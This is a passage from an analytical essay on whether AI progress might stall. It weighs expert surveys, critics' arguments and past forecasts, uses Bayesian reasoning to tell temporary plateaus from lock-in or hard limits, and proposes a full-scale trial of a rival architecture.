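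Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, told Live Science that AI companies can't admit a mistake and leave the market for several years while they owe investors hundreds of billions of dollars, so "all they can do is double down". His argument is close to the lock-in hypothesis. But companies have since moved much of their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning without leaving the market. Russell's argument is stronger for a successor to current methods that would make the companies' chips useless.

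### Newer surveys, and the missing question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and members of the public about AI. For the April and May 2026 survey wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much as human labour.

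The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it assumes the panel will agree before 2100. Combining the two medians, which is only approximate, gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and even odds by the late 2050s.

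The wording of such questions can matter more than who answers them. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave even odds of reaching it by 2047. They gave even odds of "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

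All of these questions are about reaching human level. Pollsters rarely ask about what happens afterwards, which is when a stall would occur. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents LEAP's first wave, which included a question about the state of AI in 2030. The choices were slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for progress that had stopped.

The closest survey question to this one dates from 2022, before ChatGPT. AI Impacts reports that the median researcher then gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. The median for a dramatic rise in the world's rate of technological improvement, such as a tenfold one, was 80 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent in the first answer includes lock-in, hard limits, wars, deliberate halts and AI that is better but not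 vastly better. The median researcher therefore presumably thought a stall caused by lock-in was much less likely than 40 per cent.

A deliberate halt has become easier to imagine. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

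### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, argues that text contains too little information about the world. He estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. Over the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, that would total about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. AMI Labs therefore trains its models on video and other sensory data.

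One of LeCun's older arguments has held up less well. If a model has a fixed chance e of going wrong at each piece of text, its chance of getting all n pieces right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1 per cent, it would get an answer of 10,000 pieces right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models do much better than that on long answers because they can notice and correct mistakes.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and that AI needs to combine them with symbolic reasoning. The AAAI survey supports this, as 62 per cent of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt,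 Google's former chief executive, that AI would make the kind of mathematical progress it then made in 2026. That September, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Marcus could fairly reply that a later proof, of the Riemann hypothesis in November, was written as code for Lean, a symbolic system, though a language model did much of the work of finding it.

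Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He objects that they imitate what people say and have no goals in the world. People and animals learn throughout their lives from the results of their actions, whereas a finished model's parameters stay fixed.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel two months later that models generalise far worse than people do, and doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform them. He expected the current approach to stall in much the same way at every company, though he thought the companies could still have enormous revenue when it did. He complained that the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. Of everything the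 well-known critics have said, this comes closest to describing a stall by lock-in. But Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to twenty years, and founded a company to build one.

Llion Jones shares the complaint about narrowness and has drastically cut back on his own transformer work.

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that language models will become useful tools throughout the economy but never reach AGI, and that someone will then develop a different approach, probably in the 2030s. It expects pretraining to keep making progress, but not enough. Ruthenis is "not fully committed to this model yet" and is watching for better agents and longer reasoning, both of which have since improved a lot. The prediction about AGI could still come true, but the successor would then arrive in roughly four to thirteen years, too soon for a durable ceiling.

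A commenter on *A Bear Case* argued for the opposite timing, with any breakthroughs that depend on scaling likelier before about 2030 than after. The commenter reasoned that scaling will probably slow down between 2028 and 2034, because faster scaling takes exponentially more money.

If these critics are right, AI may stop improving below human level, and people would have to find a better approach themselves. The critics don't predict that the field would then stick with the current approach, and several of them have already raised money to work on alternatives.

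### Keeping both outcomes open

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that AI might surpass experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or might improve only in "normal" ways. Carlini acknowledged dismissing language models as toys until about 2021, and still believed that something fundamental would eventually stop their exponential growth, but had "no earthly idea" what.

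Carlini compares a possible AI plateau to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, then fell by half within about five years, and the agency stopped sending people to the Moon. Funding cuts caused that plateau, without any technological lock-in. Carlini also points out that Moon landings earned no money. By Todd's account, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, so investors have more reason to keep funding AI than taxpayers had to keep funding Moon landings.

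### Patel, Erdil and the case for speed

TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025) summarises a 2025 interview in which Patel gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of stagnation lasting fifty years or more, almost entirely because deep learning might be the wrong paradigm. Such a stall would be lock-in only if a better paradigm was within reach. Elsewhere he gave a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast.

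Patel changed his mind in November 2026 and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). His main reason is that AI now solves well-defined problems in mathematics by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. He thinks AI research rewards the same abilities, because laboratories care whether a method works, not whether a theory explains it.

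The transformer is Patel's example. By 2017 many researchers had identified attention as a way to train in parallel, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless search through existing ideas might have found it sooner. That is encouraging for successors that reuse known parts and whose advantages show up in a quick test, but less so for one that depends on asking a new question. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions yet.

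Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself explosively using a roughly fixed supply of chips and real data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent.

Erdil's earlier interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. On that view automation takes a long time because so many other things have to change with it, so Erdil's late date for AGI does not mean he expects AI to plateau. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

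Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

### How earlier predictions turned out

People have been wrong in both directions. The table leaves out the logistic forecast of time horizons, which failed within months.

| Prediction | Made in | What followed |
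|---|---|---|
| A machine as intelligent as an average person in three to eight years (Marvin Minsky) | 1970 | Nothing close for decades |
| Radiologists obsolete within five years (Geoffrey Hinton) | 2016 | Hospitals still employ them |
| Deep learning is "hitting a wall" (Marcus) | 2022 | ChatGPT that year, GPT-4 the next |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | 2024 | Missed |
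| No AI solution to a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054 (median researcher) | 2024 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude followed in November |
| Progress is stagnating and GPT-5 may never appear (Live Science) | 2025 | GPT-5 in August 2025, then faster progress |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true, the one about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Most of the failed predictions came from optimists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd concludes nearly the opposite about the last eighteen months, finding that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and only company leaders were too optimistic. Advances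 that company leaders expected in six months generally took six to eighteen.

Both can be right, because the ledger focuses on the most prominent predictions and counts late ones as wrong. A delay of a year hardly matters to the question of whether AI could stall for twenty. According to Todd, events have so far moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid progress.

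The LEAP panel's near-term forecasts show that AI can progress faster than experts expect. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days later, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

However, most of these underestimates concern tests with clear answers. Forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now, as Todd acknowledges. Eighteen months of good forecasts are also little evidence that a prediction for the 2040s will be accurate.

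### How far to trust them

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain from their position. Company leaders raise money by promising rapid progress, while LeCun, Sutskever and Jones run companies whose appeal depends partly on the current approach falling short. University researchers mostly can't afford to train the largest models, which gives them a reason to hope that progress doesn't depend only on scale. Reversals of a public position are better evidence. Patel and Todd both changed their minds in response to the same results in mathematics, though, so their two reversals are little more evidence than one would be.

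Researchers as a group have reversed direction too. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people surveyed in 2016 and again in 2019 moved the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance from 2062 to 2076. In a similar survey, that date moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Opinions that shift this much with recent news can't support a precise probability of a stall decades from now. Lee (2026), in the Korean analysis *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction. The report's previous ten predictions were specific enough to grade, and its author counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

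The experts' reasons are more useful than their predicted dates. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever all think today's systems learn too little from experience, though they disagree about the remedy. Patel had been making a similar complaint for a year and a half before November. If progress does stop, this shortcoming is a sensible first explanation to check.

Carlini advises people to name in advance something they think language models will never do, and to change their minds if the models do it. The last barrier Carlini could think of was producing new knowledge, which language models have now done with the proofs of 2026.

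## Telling a temporary plateau from a durable ceiling

Suppose the leading AI systems stop improving. A temporary plateau, lock-in and a hard limit would all produce the same flat line, so an explanation would have to come from other evidence. In the 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan suggested a way to handle questions too broad for a single yes-or-no forecast: list the indicators on which rival views differ, gather data on them, and judge which view fits best. For a plateau, the list might look like this:

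| Observation | Temporary plateau (successor on its way) | Lock-in | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals at equal compute | Some do better, and laboratories are scaling them up | Some do better, but nobody scales them up | None gets past the plateau at any size |
| Groups with different chips and methods | They stop at different levels, and one soon restarts | Those sharing the approach stop together, while outsiders still improve from further back | All stop at about the same level |
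| Cost and speed | Still improve | Still improve | Still improve, unless the limit is physical |
| Work without checkable answers | The halt shrinks as developers find ways to check more work | Mathematics and code stop too | The halt affects only this work, if feedback is the limit |
| Share of money going to rivals | Rises soon after the halt | Stays very small | Rises, without results |
| Theorem or physical bound | None explains the level | At most, one that applies only to the current approach | One explains the level and applies to every reachable approach |
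| New tests | Same halt, for a few years | Same halt | Same halt |

New tests can't separate the three explanations, but they can show whether there is a halt to explain.

### Has progress really stopped?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 tests of language models and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score the test seems to allow. They call a test stagnated if the top scores are that close but well below the maximum. A stagnated test may start to separate models again when a new approach arrives, as some did with reasoning models.

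Their saturation index is

index = e^(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

where the gap is between the best and fifth-best models. Take a test of 400 questions on which those two models score 90 and 86 per cent. With their method of estimating the error, the index is 0.86. If the scores are 50 and 46 per cent, the index is 0.94, even though every model fails about half the test. So a high index alone doesn't show that models have used up the test. Someone also has to look at the scores themselves, and at whether the questions they miss have correct answers.

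Universities and groups such as METR can write harder tests. Measures based on real work avoid some of the problems of tests, but they can fail to show progress. Cotra discusses a proposal to track the share of live issues that AI resolves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once AI can handle one type of issue, people use it for all issues of that type, and the ones left over are those it can't do, so the share could stay flat while the systems got much better.

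A single measure can also stall while capability rises. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on code the company had held back from training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year. During the slow years, reinforcement learning was making the models much more capable. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during the period and that the code sample was small.

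Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. That would help interpret any plateau, because a line that is flat over time may only mean that developers stopped training larger models.

### Rivals and the money behind them

University groups can afford to compare a rival architecture with the transformer at small scale, and AI companies can do so at any scale. The comparison has to test whether the rival's performance keeps rising where the transformer's stops, because a rival that only reaches the same level with half the compute would save money without ending the plateau.

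A fair comparison between transformers and a rival design needs to use the same training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better text improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. A rival trained on the newest text could therefore look about twelve times as efficient as a transformer trained on the oldest, even if its design were no better.

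Only the companies know how much they spend on rival approaches, and none has published a figure. Anthropic has proposed that companies report how they allocate compute, and that outside evaluators work inside them to check the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which a company would log the chip-hours and type of work for every job, then publish totals. They say the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

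That is good enough for their purpose of checking whether a company has slowed its capabilities research, but it would be far too coarse here. In the earlier illustration, a twenty-year wait required the share of research hours going to rivals to fall from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and a 6 per cent error would hide the second figure. The proposal also doesn't separate research on a successor from refinements to the transformer, and evaluators would have to decide where a hybrid belongs. The direction of change may be easier to interpret than the level. If spending on rivals didn't increase in the two years after a halt, that would be a strong sign of lock-in, even if nobody could agree on the exact share.

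### Different groups, falling costs and kinds of work

Google already trains on its own TPUs, and some Chinese companies use Huawei's chips. But these groups also differ in how much compute they have. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, so a laboratory there might stop at a lower level simply because it had too few chips.

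When several AI groups stop improving at about the same level, their results may not be independent. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and so isn't a neutral source, says they stay close to the frontier partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A group that learned mainly by distillation would stop improving soon after its source did, whatever the cause. And if every group used transformers, a shared stopping point would fit lock-in as well as a hard limit. A comparison with a group that uses a different method would be more useful for telling the two apart.

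Evaluators should track each company's best model separately. In a forum comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Tracking only the overall frontier would hide that each company sped up once, at a different time. A plateau could also reach companies at different times. Pretraining loss is hard to compare between companies because they use different data and split text into tokens differently, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared dataset for comparing it.

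Anyone who buys AI services can track cost and speed by recording the price and time needed to reach a fixed score. Prices may not reflect costs, though, because a company may sell at a loss to win customers or keep a large margin when it has no competition. Falling costs fit all three explanations, so they mainly help to test whether money is the limit. If each dollar bought ten times as much computation and the best systems still didn't improve, a shortage of money would probably not be the cause.

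Evaluators can check whether the halt affects only work without checkable answers by comparing trends on work with and without them. But a difference could also reflect what developers chose to train for. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of capability but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that a computer can easily score, in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If progress stopped on legal work but continued in mathematics, the reason might likewise be that nobody had built good training tasks for law.

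Theorists could test for a hard limit by deriving a bound and checking whether it predicts the level at which systems stopped improving. The bound would also have to cover the alternatives to transformers, because one that applied only to transformers would be a reason to switch. Predicted limits can be wrong, as they were for optical lithography. They can also be self-fulfilling, and Henderson cites a study of disk drives in which companies' predictions of a limit came true because the predictions drew money towards other technologies. Nobody knows the lowest error a model could reach in predicting text, and a model that reached it could still improve through reinforcement learning.

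### What the length of a plateau reveals

A plateau's duration is the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose that when it begins, someone gives an 80 per cent chance to a temporary plateau, 15 per cent to lock-in and 5 per cent to a hard limit. Temporary plateaus last two years on average and lock-ins twenty, each with the same chance of ending every year, and a hard limit never ends. Bayes' rule then gives

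new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(−years flat ÷ average length)

The last factor is 1 for a hard limit. After three flat years, the three products are 0.179, 0.129 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total gives about 50, 36 and 14 per cent.

| Years flat | Temporary | Lock-in | Hard limit | Chance the plateau lasts at least 20 years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 11% |
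| 1 | 72% | 21% | 7% | 16% |
| 3 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 29% |
| 6 | 20% | 55% | 25% | 52% |
| 10 | 4% | 62% | 34% | 72% |

As a plateau continues, the odds that it is temporary rather than caused by lock-in halve about every eighteen months, and lock-in becomes the more likely of the two after 3.7 years. The odds favoring lock-in over a hard limit start at three to one and take nearly fourteen years to halve, so they would not be even until the plateau had lasted 22 years.

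The results depend heavily on the starting figures:

| Start (temporary / lock-in / hard limit) | After three flat years | After six flat years |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 50 / 36 / 14 | 20 / 55 / 25 |
| 95 / 4 / 1 | 83 / 13 / 4 | 54 / 34 / 12 |
| 80 / 5 / 15 | 48 / 12 / 40 | 18 / 16 / 66 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 26 / 34 / 40 | 8 / 39 / 53 |
| 80 / 15 / 5, but temporary plateaus average 4.5 years | 70 / 22 / 8 | 57 / 30 / 13 |

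Someone who starts out 95 per cent confident that the plateau is temporary will still think that the most likely explanation after six years. Swapping the starting probabilities for lock-in and a hard limit reverses which of the two seems responsible, and no realistic amount of waiting would correct a mistake in those probabilities.

The assumed length of a temporary plateau matters just as much. The last row uses 4.5 years, the typical wait between improvements in Sood and colleagues' data. Two years is a reasonable assumption if the successor runs on existing chips, but a successor that needed new chips might take four to six years even if companies started at once. In that case, six years without improvement would not suggest a durable ceiling, as long as someone was visibly building the chips.

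OpenAI's loss figures are a real example of how this kind of reasoning can go wrong. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Using the first row of the table, someone watching only that measure would have given about even odds that the slowdown was temporary, but within months the loss was falling faster than ever.

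Other observations can distinguish lock-in from a hard limit much better than the passage of time can. Suppose that after three flat years, researchers find a rival approach whose advantage grows with scale, and no laboratory is scaling it up. Say the chance of seeing this is 60 per cent under lock-in, 20 per cent in a temporary plateau and 5 per cent under a hard limit, where it would be a false lead. The probability of lock-in then rises from 36 to 67 per cent, while a temporary plateau falls from 50 to 31 per cent and a hard limit from 14 to 2 per cent. The odds of lock-in against a hard limit rise twelvefold, to about 31 to 1. Time alone would take fifty years to change those odds by the same factor, and could only shift them towards a hard limit.

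The 60, 20 and 5 are guesses. Combining several observations this way as if they were independent would also be a mistake. If five companies all neglect a rival approach because they read the same disappointing paper, that is closer to one observation than five.

### Other causes of a halt

A deliberate slowdown would be easy to mistake for lock-in or a hard limit. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits for pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor AI. Kaplan is open to shared measures for pacing but warns that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, goes further and calls for legislation that includes speed limits, but considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

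If companies kept to such a limit, they would all stop at the same loss at about the same time, as we would expect from a hard limit. But the public commitment would reveal the cause, as would the pace of progress after it ended. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better methods they weren't allowed to use. If the limit were lifted, they could catch up very quickly using the approach they already had, whereas leaving a lock-in requires a different approach. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports from Anthropic's analysis that laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, so capability might keep rising in the meantime.

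A collapse in funding would leave different traces from lock-in. Leicht argued in 2024 that investors might withdraw if AI didn't make enough profit, but that cheaper computation would eventually make further progress worth paying for. Leicht imagines language models arriving when computation was a hundred times cheaper. A hundredfold gain would take about eleven years at the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in chips that Genewein and colleagues estimate. In a collapse, company accounts would show spending falling before performance levelled off, and research on transformers would lose funding along with research on their rivals, whereas under lock-in transformers would still be well funded.

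AI progress might seem to plateau in public while continuing inside the companies. Companies that used their AI mainly for AI research, as Cotra fears, might release only enough products to keep going. Some gap between public and private models already exists, since OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model ahead of anything it has released. Outsiders could not use test scores alone to rule out a much larger gap. Evaluators with access similar to that of a company's own risk staff could rule one out, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

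A single company can also get stuck. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, gw (2026) attributes OpenAI's slow years to two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining, and says a fix then let the company apply the research it had accumulated. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If other companies keep improving with the same approach, the problem is specific to the company that is stuck, but nobody could make that comparison if there were only one company at the frontier.

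### A full-scale trial

The most direct test of lock-in would be to fund training a promising rival approach at the size of the leading models. Small trials can miss the value of the scale-dependent methods that Davidson describes.

Full-scale training is less expensive than it sounds. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips would need about 130 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $125 million. Failed runs, tuning and staff might multiply the cost by five, to about $625 million, which is still less than 0.1 per cent of a year's capital spending on AI.

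The organisers would need to settle several things in advance:

- The rival and a transformer would have to learn from the same data, with similar effort spent on tuning each. This probably means that an AI company would have to take part, because outsiders lack the best data.
- Training would go up in steps, for example from 10²³ operations to 10²⁶ by factors of ten. The steps before the last would add only about 11 per cent to the computing bill, and the organisers could stop early if the rival fell further behind at each one.
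- The measure of success would be performance on difficult work as well as loss, after reinforcement learning for both designs.
- The organisers would publish the result whichever design won.

A single company might not want to pay for a result its competitors could use. A government could pay for it instead, or several companies could share the cost, much as Intel, Samsung and TSMC did for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

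Rival methods that need new chips are harder to test fairly. If such a method ran on GPUs at a fiftieth of normal efficiency, a full-size trial would cost over $6 billion. But a trial at 10²⁴ useful operations would cost about $63 million and would show how well the method learns at a serious scale before anyone paid for a new chip.

A failed trial would be only weak evidence against lock-in. Suppose that, if lock-in were real, the organisers would have a one-in-five chance of picking the neglected approach. After three flat years, a failed trial would then lower the odds of lock-in against a hard limit by only a fifth, from 2.6 to 2.1. Failures of several very different rival approaches would be more informative.

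The trial might also restart progress in the old technology. Henderson cites research showing that iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators competed with them, and that better gas lighting nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. If transformers began to improve again because a rival threatened them, the plateau would have come partly from a lack of competition.

If the rival clearly rose above the plateau, that would rule out a hard limit at that level. The companies' response would then distinguish between the other two explanations. If they adopted the new approach within a year or two, they had been waiting for proof. If they knew the result, could afford the switch and would gain from it, but were still training only transformers five years later, the field would be locked in.
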